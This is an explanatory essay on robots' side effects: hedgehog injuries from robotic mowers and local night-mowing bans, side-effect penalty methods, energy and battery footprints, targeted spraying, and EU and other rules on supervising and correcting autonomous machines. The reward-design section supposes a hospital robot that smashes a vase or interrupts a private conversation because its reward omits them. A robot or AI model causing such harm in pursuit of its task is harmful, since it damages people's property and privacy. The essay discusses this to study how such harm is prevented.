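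Nobody knows how many hedgehogs robotic mowers injure. Berger (2023), in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, collected reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts, of which at least 47% died. String trimmers and other tools can cause such cuts too. German noise rules forbid most powered garden tools on Sundays but allow robotic mowers, so if the other tools caused most of the injuries, fewer should occur on Sundays. Berger found no drop on Sundays. This is only weak evidence that robotic mowers were responsible, because the reports came from volunteers in a Facebook group and the time of injury was often unknown.

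### Night-time bans

An owner can protect most hedgehogs by changing the mower's schedule. This takes a minute and works all season without anyone watching the lawn. Rasmussen and colleagues recommend mowing only in daylight and checking the grass for animals first. Some German authorities have made daylight-only robotic mowing compulsory. Since October 2024, Cologne has banned robotic mowing from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise, according to the city's leaflet *Igelschutz in Ihrem Garten*. Erlangen bans it from 7 pm to 8 am. The district of Kassel introduced its own ban in July 2026, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026).

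In February 2026, Oberhausen banned robotic mowers at night to protect hedgehogs, using the same hours as Cologne. Its order, Stadt Oberhausen's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern zum Schutz von Igeln*, exempts green roofs, where hedgehogs are unlikely to be. It covers only machines that mow by themselves without remote control, so a person could still operate a mower by remote control at night.

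Other authorities consider a local ban unnecessary or unworkable. In Switzerland, the government of the canton of Bern opposed one in November 2026, although the cantonal parliament has yet to decide. According to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026), the government argued that injuring a hedgehog is already a crime, that officials lack the staff to enforce a ban, and that punishing actual harm is better than punishing behaviour that might cause it. Karlsruhe also declined to act, having received no complaints about night mowing and no reports of injured hedgehogs, according to Stadt Karlsruhe's *Sachstand Allgemeinverfügung zum Schutz von Igeln und anderen nachtaktiven Kleintieren vor Mährobotern* (2026).

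Stadt Oberhausen has a good answer to the argument about actual harm. Injured hedgehogs usually hide, and other animals often eat the dead ones, so officials would seldom find a case to punish. Berger's data support this, since at least 60% of the hedgehogs had been hurt more than 12 hours before anyone found them. For the same reason, Karlsruhe's lack of reports is weak evidence that its hedgehogs are safe. Enforcement is a fairer objection. Cologne told Karlsruhe that it had received no reports of violations, which could mean that owners obey the ban or that nobody checks.

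A national rule would at least be easier for owners and manufacturers to follow. Officials advised Stadt München against a city ban because of legal doubts and recommended seeking a federal ban instead, which the association of German cities backed in January 2026. PUBLICUS's *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026) argues that German law already forbids robotic mowing by day as well, because the machines constantly kill small animals, including insects. Ordinary mowers kill insects too, so this argument depends heavily on how much more often the robots mow.

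Better detection could eventually make the timetable less important. TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* describes one attempt. Such a detector would have to pass collision tests before an owner could reasonably rely on it at night.

### Why robots disturb what their task leaves out

The mower's task is to keep the grass short inside a boundary, and nothing in that task distinguishes a hedgehog from a clump of grass. Its designers added sensors that stop the blades when something lifts the machine, but mainly to protect people. More generally, a robot gives no weight to anything its reward omits. The hospital robot rewarded only for fast deliveries would break a vase in its path or interrupt a private conversation, because its reward accounts for neither.

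Designers call such a change a side effect if the task did not require it. They could write a separate rule for each thing a robot should not disturb, such as a vase or a hearing aid, but they would never finish the list. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on disturbing things that doesn't depend on such a list.

### A penalty for changing what is still possible

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced one of the best-known versions. It reduces the robot's reward when an action changes how well the robot could pursue other goals:

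R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

As in Q-learning, s is the situation, a is the action and Q is the total reward the robot can expect. The other terms are:

- **R(s, a)** is the ordinary reward for the task.
- **Qᵢ(s, a)** is the expected total for some other goal, i, if the robot took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
- **Qᵢ(s, no action)** is the same total if the robot does nothing now.
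- **Σ** adds up the differences over all the other goals.
- **λ** sets how heavily the changes count.
- **R′(s, a)** is the reward the robot actually maximises.

The robot never pursues the other goals. They only measure what it would still be able to do.

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a meal across a day room, and a vase stands in its path. Driving straight through breaks the vase and earns 10 points, a slower detour earns 8, and doing nothing earns 0. The designers choose moving the vase to the windowsill and reaching a charger on the far side of the room as two other goals.

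| Action | Value for moving the vase | Value for reaching the charger | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Straight through | 0 | 6 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Detour | 5 | 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The detour also counts as a change, partly because it brings the robot closer to the charger, and the formula penalises gains as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that penalising both helps to avoid giving a system an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

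The robot now compares 10 − 7λ for driving straight through, 8 − 2λ for the detour and 0 for staying put:

| λ | Straight through | Detour | No action | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 5 | −25 | −2 | 0 | Stays where it is |

Any λ between 0.4 and 4 produces the detour. The robot does damage if λ is lower, and the patient never gets the meal if it is higher. Designers don't know this range in advance, and it depends on the size of the rewards and the choice of other goals. They could start with a high λ and lower it until the robot begins to move. Here the robot would first move when λ fell just below 4, and it would take the detour.

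The other goals don't have to be designed with the vase in mind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produced careful but effective behaviour even when a computer generated the goals at random, probably because destroying something tends to change the prospects of many goals at once. But the experiments used gridworlds, simple simulations on a board of squares. A robot in a real room would have to estimate every Q from camera images, and a wrong estimate could hide the damage.

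The formula also measures the robot's own abilities, which may have little to do with the harm. A mower that runs over a hedgehog can still mow, return to its charger and cross the lawn, so the penalty is close to zero unless one of its other goals depends on a live hedgehog. Even such a goal wouldn't help if the mower's sensors can't distinguish the animal from the grass. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline, for instance when the robot is halfway through lifting a patient.

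The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ during operation with conformal methods, like those used in KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask for help. This guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes but, as with KnowNo's success rate, a good average can still include a few serious failures.

### Learning which side effects matter

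A general penalty treats a moved chair and a broken heirloom alike if they change the robot's options equally. People know the difference, so a robot could learn it from them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) starts with a robot that assumes none of its actions has bad side effects. The robot then asks a person about some of its actions and learns a separate penalty from the answers.

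The person can answer in several forms, and each teaches something different:

- **Approval:** the person accepts or rejects an action. The robot treats every rejected action as severe unless the person also says how bad it is.
- **Correction:** the person steps in with an acceptable action. The robot assumes that every other action in that situation is unacceptable, so a nurse who steers it left around a vase also teaches it, perhaps wrongly, not to go right.
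- **Ranking:** the person picks the safer of two actions. If both are safe, the robot still marks one as unacceptable.
- **Demonstration:** the person shows a safe action, and the robot marks its own choice as unacceptable if it differs.

The robot can't ask about everything, so it groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers showed it was wrong. It also chooses the form of each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be, how much effort it takes the person to answer, and how likely they are to do so. A classifier then extends the answers to situations the robot hasn't asked about.

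In their vase example, breaking a vase is a mild side effect on carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. The experiments set a penalty of 5 for mild effects and 10 for severe ones. With the rewards from the day room, and equal weight on the task and the penalty, the short cut would be worth 10 − 5 = 5 on carpet and 10 − 10 = 0 on a hard floor. The detour is worth 8, so the robot would take it in both cases. If the detour were long enough to earn only 4, the robot would break the vase on the carpet but not the one on the hard floor. Whoever sets the penalties therefore decides how much damage a faster delivery justifies.

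Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method only in simulation and assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate. That assumption is plausible when a vase breaks in front of a nurse, but it fails when an injured hedgehog crawls under a hedge or a heavy farm robot slowly compacts soil over several seasons. Someone has to look for such damage before anyone can teach the robot to avoid it.

### Energy, batteries and waste

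A penalty on a single action doesn't account for the electricity and materials that a robot uses over its life. The American company Figure says its humanoid's 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery lasts about five hours, which implies an average power use of 460 watts. At eight hours a day, the robot would use about 3.7 kilowatt-hours daily and 1,340 a year, not counting charging losses.

Computing can take a large share of a robot's energy. In *Data Centers on Wheels* (2022), Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman calculated that a billion self-driving cars, each driving an hour a day with an 840-watt computer, would cause about as much greenhouse gas pollution as all the world's data centres did at the time. Such a computer would add almost a fifth to the energy an electric car uses for driving, if the car covers 15 miles of city streets in an hour at 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile.

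Training uses more energy at once, but one trained model can serve a whole fleet. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, took about 21,500 hours of processor time to train. At the processors' maximum of 400 watts, that is 8.6 megawatt-hours. Training its underlying language model had already taken about 184,000 hours, or 74 megawatt-hours. Together, that is about as much electricity as 61 of the humanoids above use in a year. It is far more than a fleet of ten would use in that time, but very little compared with a fleet of 10,000. These figures leave out cooling and failed experiments, and newer models may need much more energy.

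Batteries add to the total because they wear out. In a 2019 review, IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, estimated that making lithium-ion batteries for vehicles emits 61 to 106 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of capacity. At that rate, making the humanoid's battery would emit roughly 140 to 240 kilograms. If each battery lasts 1,000 full charges, the robot will wear out about three in five years, and making them will emit 420 to 730 kilograms. Generating the robot's electricity over the same period would emit about 2,700 kilograms on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or about 340 kilograms on one that emits 50 grams. On a clean grid, a longer-lasting battery would therefore reduce emissions more than a more efficient motor would.

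Robots are still a tiny part of the world's electronic waste. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* counted 62 million tonnes in 2022, of which only 22.3% was documented as properly collected and recycled. A year's production of 50,000 humanoids, at 50 kilograms each, would weigh 2,500 tonnes, or 0.004% of the 2022 total. The share will grow with sales, and faster if robots have short lives.

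A working robot can quickly become waste if its maker goes out of business. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let owners run a server themselves. A robot that does its essential computing on board would not need such software to keep working.

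### Savings from targeted spraying

Robots can also reduce environmental damage. A conventional sprayer covers a whole field with herbicide. A targeted sprayer uses cameras and a trained model to detect weeds, and opens only the nozzles above them. The American manufacturer John Deere reported that its See & Spray system cut herbicide use by an average of 59% on more than a million acres in 2024, and by nearly half on five million acres in 2025.

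These are the manufacturer's own averages, and savings will be smaller in a weedy field than in a clean one. Deere also reports millions of gallons saved, but those are gallons of spray mix, which is mostly water, so the percentages are more informative. A farmer who would otherwise have sprayed only part of the field saves less than the comparison suggests.

Setting the sprayer's sensitivity involves a trade-off much like choosing λ. At a high setting, the machine sprays anything that might be a weed, so it saves less herbicide. At a low setting, it misses weeds, which may then spread seed and require more herbicide the next year. The farmer has to check the field afterwards to find out which is happening, because the herbicide left in the tank shows only how much the machine sprayed.

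### What an operator can notice

An operator on shift can prevent damage that is visible, local and slow enough to interrupt. On a farm, an operator can stop a robotic sprayer when the wind starts to carry herbicide towards a stream. In a hospital, a technician can notice that a robot needs charging twice as often as the others, which may mean a dragging brake or a worn battery. Neither can see the emissions from training the robot's model, and the robot reaches them too late for them to choose a battery that staff can replace.

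| Effect | What people can do while the robot is in use | What depends on design or purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Injured wildlife | Check the ground; mow by day | Detection, blade guards, tests on each model |
| Damaged belongings | Stop the robot; report the damage | Side-effect penalties; cameras that detect the objects |
| Herbicide drift | Stop in high wind; adjust the sensitivity | Nozzles, weed detection, automatic wind limits |
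| Electricity | Report unusual consumption; avoid needless trips | Weight, motors, computing hardware, size of the model |
| Batteries and waste | Report faults early; return old parts | Replaceable batteries, spare parts, independence from the maker's servers |

The right-hand column contains most of the large savings. Much of it is left to buyers because the environmental requirements in European machinery law mainly concern pesticide sprayers. A hospital could ask each bidder for the electricity used per delivery, the price of a replacement battery, and a promise of parts and software updates for ten years. It could also require that the robot keep working if the manufacturer closes. The technician can't negotiate these terms from the control room, but the hospital could use the technician's records of charging, breakdowns and discarded parts to check whether the supplier had kept its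 promises.

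## What laws and standards require

A hospital should not have to negotiate for a robot that people can stop and correct. The main European law on this is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation. According to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), it becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The old directive was based on the assumption that every moving machine has a driver, whether on board, on foot or at a remote control, and it set no requirements for machines that drive themselves.

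The Regulation mainly binds manufacturers. Before selling a robot, a manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, and attach the CE mark to declare that it complies. An independent body must also assess some machines. Mahler explains that these include robots in which a "self-evolving" machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as an emergency stop. If current technology can't fully meet an Annex III requirement, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

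### Which robots the Regulation covers

The Regulation covers robots only as machinery, which it defines broadly enough to include almost anything with a drive system and a moving part. The hospital's delivery cart is therefore covered, but robotaxis come under vehicle law. The Regulation also excludes machines designed for military or police purposes. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already apply to them, so a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is not covered. A humanoid that washes dishes might also count as a household appliance, although it is far stronger than the machines lawmakers probably had in mind.

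Mahler also lists robots for artistic performances among the exclusions, but the exclusion in the text applies only to machinery "intended to move performers", such as a stage lift. A humanoid that does the dancing itself is probably still covered. This matters because many humanoids now on sale are for entertainment and performance.

Robotic mowers count as machinery, since the Commission's guidance on the old directive doesn't treat garden machines as household appliances. But the Regulation does little to protect hedgehogs. Depending on its risks, a self-driving machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect obstacles around it, or both. It only has to detect obstacles that could endanger people, domestic animals or its own safe operation. A hedgehog is not a domestic animal and is unlikely to endanger a mower. The environmental requirements apply only to machinery that spreads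 pesticides, such as robotic sprayers, which must be designed to prevent drift and let the operator stop spraying immediately. Mower makers have no comparable duty towards wildlife.

### Correctable, but protected from dangerous changes

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets three requirements for the control systems of machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy:

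- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- Safety systems based on software must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The same section requires manufacturers to prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard. This applies whether an operator or the machine makes the change, including while the machine is learning. A cart that learned to take corners faster than its risk assessment allowed would not meet this requirement.

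So the robot must allow corrections and block dangerous changes. These requirements are compatible because both aim at safety. For example, halving the cart's speed in a ward for patients with dementia is a correction, but the software should block an attempt to double it. But nobody can classify every change in advance. A retrained model may drop fewer cups but bump into more people, and its developers will find out only by testing it.

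The manufacturer therefore has to decide beforehand how much the hospital may change. It could fix the maximum speed, force and area, let staff adjust the robot within those limits, and require a new risk assessment for anything else. Mahler points out that this is difficult because users, not manufacturers, often choose a robot's tasks and where it works. If the hospital opens a new ward, the cart's "movement space" has to grow, and someone has to establish that the cart can use the new corridor safely. Adding an arm or updating the software could similarly expand the cart's tasks. Mahler leaves these problems to future standards.

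If a hospital changes a robot in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change adds a hazard that calls for new guards or protective devices, the hospital takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the whole machine. This rule discourages reckless changes, but it could also deter a hospital from repairing a robot whose maker has closed. Section 1.2.1 requires that correction be possible but doesn't specify who must provide it, how quickly, or for how many years.

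It is also unclear which learned models count as self-evolving. Mahler notes that the Regulation doesn't explain how such behaviour arises, and reasonably infers that machine learning can produce it. A robot that keeps learning in the hospital clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a vision-language-action model does if its maker trains it once and then leaves it unchanged. If such models don't qualify, the explicit duty to remain correctable could fail to cover many of the most capable robots.

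The robot must be able to keep decision data for one year and a log of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software from tampering and make the robot collect evidence of any intervention in it. An investigator would need much of this information after an accident, but the decision data and the log exist only to show the authorities that the machine complies. An injured visitor has no right to them under the Regulation, although Mahler notes that other laws might require their disclosure.

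### Supervised, but with few powers

The Regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. A learning robot arm bolted to the floor therefore has no supervisor in this legal sense. Section 3.2.4 covers the "supervisory function", meaning the equipment through which a supervisor receives information and gives orders from a distance:

- It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require them to step in.
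- It may let the supervisor do only three things: stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- It may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

With this equipment, the hospital's technician could park a cart that was blocking a wheelchair user, but couldn't steer it around a bed or send it to another ward. These limits prevent a technician with a blurry camera view, or a hacker who breaks into the control room, from ordering the cart through a crowd. The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself even while following the supervisor's orders, so the cart should still brake for a visitor the technician has overlooked.

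If a robot needs more help than this, the person helping it needs a different legal role. The Regulation allows a "driver" to guide a machine by remote control under separate rules, such as a requirement that the machine stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time. The technician could presumably switch the cart to a remote-control mode and become its driver. Remote assistance is harder to classify. For example, confirming that a half-open door is safe to pass may be the quickest way to free a stuck robot, but it is neither driving nor one of the three permitted orders.

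Read strictly, the visibility condition would also require the equipment to block all of the technician's commands, including stop, if the camera fails, which is when the technician has most reason to stop the robot. The robot should stop by itself in that case, but it would be safer to require a clear view only for starting or moving the robot.

The Commission's forthcoming guide could clear up some of this, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in November 2026 only four chapters had been published, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The chapters on autonomous mobile machines and AI safety functions were still unfinished.

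The most important gap concerns staffing. Autonomous machines need a supervisory function only "where relevant", and section 3.2.4 doesn't explain when that is. Mahler concludes that the Regulation enables human supervision without specifying when it is required or how to staff it. The rule that the function must be active applies to equipment, not people, so the console could be on while the technician is at lunch or busy with one of fifty other robots. The function is defined as involving "non permanent" surveillance, and section 3.2.4 doesn't limit how many robots one person may supervise.

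The duty to alert supervisors is more demanding. Failure detectors for vision-language-action models have performed poorly in unfamiliar settings, so a manufacturer that relied on one would struggle to show that its robot reports "unforeseen" dangers. The manufacturer would probably have to combine several kinds of sensors and checks, and keep the robot in more predictable places.

### Concentration and explanations

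Section 1.1.6 covers the strain that machines put on the people who work with them. Designers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles such as avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This fits the evidence that attention declines within the first half hour of monitoring. The principle would count against a control room where a technician had to watch ten camera feeds all day in case one robot made a mistake.

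The section protects "operators". The Regulation's definition of that term includes people who operate, adjust, repair or move a machine, but doesn't mention those who supervise it. Supervisors can start, stop and park the robot, so it seems sensible to count them as operators too. Otherwise, the rule against lengthy monitoring would not protect the people whose main job is to monitor.

Where relevant, a self-evolving robot must also respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or other movements, and tell operators "what it is going to do and why". Mahler points out that only operators are entitled to this explanation, while a visitor is entitled just to an appropriate response.

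A robot's actions are harder to explain when a learned model controls them. The cart could announce "patient ahead" if a separate detector had made it stop. If a vision-language-action model slowed the cart, the software could generate a plausible reason that had little to do with the calculation behind the movement. To give reliable reasons, a manufacturer may have to design parts of the robot for that purpose.

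Section 1.3.7 gives bystanders some protection by requiring designers to consider psychological stress as well as dangerous contact. Mahler gives the example of a tall robot that intimidates patients, children or elderly people. A manufacturer could therefore fail to meet this requirement even if its robot never touched anyone.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a more general rule on human oversight. Its current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it. A provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") to carry out, or both.

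As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

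The last point suits robots well because it accounts for the fact that an abrupt stop may not be safe. The second is weaker because people who know they tend to rely too much on a machine may still do so. Article 14 sets no numerical test, such as a minimum share of staged faults that a supervisor must catch.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. This would have filled part of the gap that Mahler found in the Machinery Regulation, but only for robots with high-risk AI, which in machinery mainly meant learned systems that perform safety functions. A model that only chose how to grip a cup might not have counted as high-risk.

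### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery

The EU changed this arrangement before it took effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments moved the Machinery Regulation from one part of an AI Act annex to another, so the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

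| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus, which takes machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone AI systems, such as those used in employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in other products; deadline for the replacement machinery rules |

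The replacement must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, so unless the Commission adds something similar, these rules will not require a hospital to put a competent person in charge of a robot, even though the robot must be designed for oversight. National governments could impose that duty themselves, since the Machinery Regulation lets them set requirements to protect people who use machines.

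The Commission will also have to reconcile two rules on what a supervisor may do. Article 14 refers to overriding or reversing a system's output, while section 3.2.4 allows a supervisor only to stop the robot, start it or move it to safety. The Commission could count stopping the robot as overriding it, which would keep the supervisor's powers narrow, or it could add a carefully limited way to correct the robot remotely.

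Machines that are also medical devices remain under the AI Act's own high-risk regime, so the hospital's cart and a robot that lifts patients could face different oversight rules. The AI Act also exempts models first sold before August 2028 until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Manufacturers therefore don't have to redesign existing products at once, but they have a reason to delay a major safety improvement that would bring a robot under the new rules.

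### Duplicate rules or weaker protection

The argument for the move is that a manufacturer shouldn't have to satisfy two similar laws for one machine. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes how AI safety components in machinery could have faced obligations under both. Mahler had identified overlaps in human oversight and record-keeping before the change. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires logs of "events" to be kept for at least six months. A company could comply with both, but it would have to spend money working out whether one set of records was enough, which wouldn't necessarily make the robot safer.

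The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the change as removing overlapping requirements while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that several political groups thought the package did too little to simplify the law, while the Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act at all.

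Trade unions object that workers have lost definite protections in exchange for a promise. Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the European Trade Union Confederation's position in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift with an AI system designed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and the Omnibus lists several of them.

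They also describe the period until August 2028 as a limbo, which is only partly fair. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products had not yet begun to apply, and the Omnibus postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for other products too. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its new rules no later than other products do. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation does cover AI to some extent, since it requires self-evolving machines to keep safety records and remain correctable. But it has no close equivalent to the AI Act's rules on training data quality, which could matter a great deal if a braking system fails to recognise someone.

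Their objection is stronger if the Commission is late, because the high-risk rules will now start only once the Commission has written them. Previously, they would have started automatically on a set date. The Parliament or the Council can object within two months, and either can extend that period by two more, so the Commission should finish by the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers need the text well before then to design robots around it.

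Until the EU recognises standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani rightly reply that "standards cannot replace the law", since a standard explains how to meet a legal duty but can't create one.

They also worry about how the law defines a "safety component". The Omnibus narrows the term to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or automation, and it relies on the provider's declared purpose. According to the Parliament's summary, such functions are exempt from the high-risk rules only if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. That condition is essential for robots because a manufacturer might describe the model that moves a robot's arms as "automation" even though it could break a patient's wrist.

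### ISO 10218 and other standards

Technical standards will supply much of the detail that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. They are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In practice, standards therefore often set how far a robot must be able to see or how quickly it must stop.

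ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools, fences and surroundings. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and the limits on contact between robots and people that ISO had published separately. It also treats collaboration as a feature of a particular application rather than of a robot, since an arm that is safe to work beside is no longer safe if someone fits it with a knife.

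The standard is written for industry and doesn't cover healthcare, consumer products or places open to the public. A hospital supplier can use its methods but can't rely on it to show that a robot is safe in a ward. Walking robots have a further problem, because Annex III requires machines to be stable and not to create a hazard when they lose power. The standard for walking robots is still a draft.

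### The United States, Britain and China

American workplace law has no equivalent of section 3.2.4. The federal workplace-safety agency has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on employers' general duty to protect workers from serious recognised hazards and on voluntary standards such as the American version of ISO 10218. For robotaxis, Senator Markey's investigation found no federal standard on remote assistance. States have gone further, and since July 2026 California has required driverless-car companies to keep a telephone line open for emergency crews and to equip each car so that crews beside it can speak to a remote human operator.

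British law specifies more clearly who must supervise, but only for road vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The government plans to fully implement the system in the second half of 2027. Great Britain's machinery regulations date from 2008 and follow the EU's old directive, so lawmakers did not write them with self-evolving robots in mind. Northern Ireland will follow the new EU Regulation.

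In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully driverless taxis use remote safety officers in approved areas, with at least one officer for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. Waymo's agents do a different job, since they answer questions and don't watch the cars, but the comparison shows how much a legal ratio can change the cost of a fleet.

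For humanoids, China has so far relied more on guidance and standards. Shanghai's 2024 guidelines call for makers to set up risk warnings and emergency responses, and for users to receive training. In 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a national framework for humanoid standards that covers safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards, and manufacturers will need the standards themselves to know what a supervisor must be able to do.
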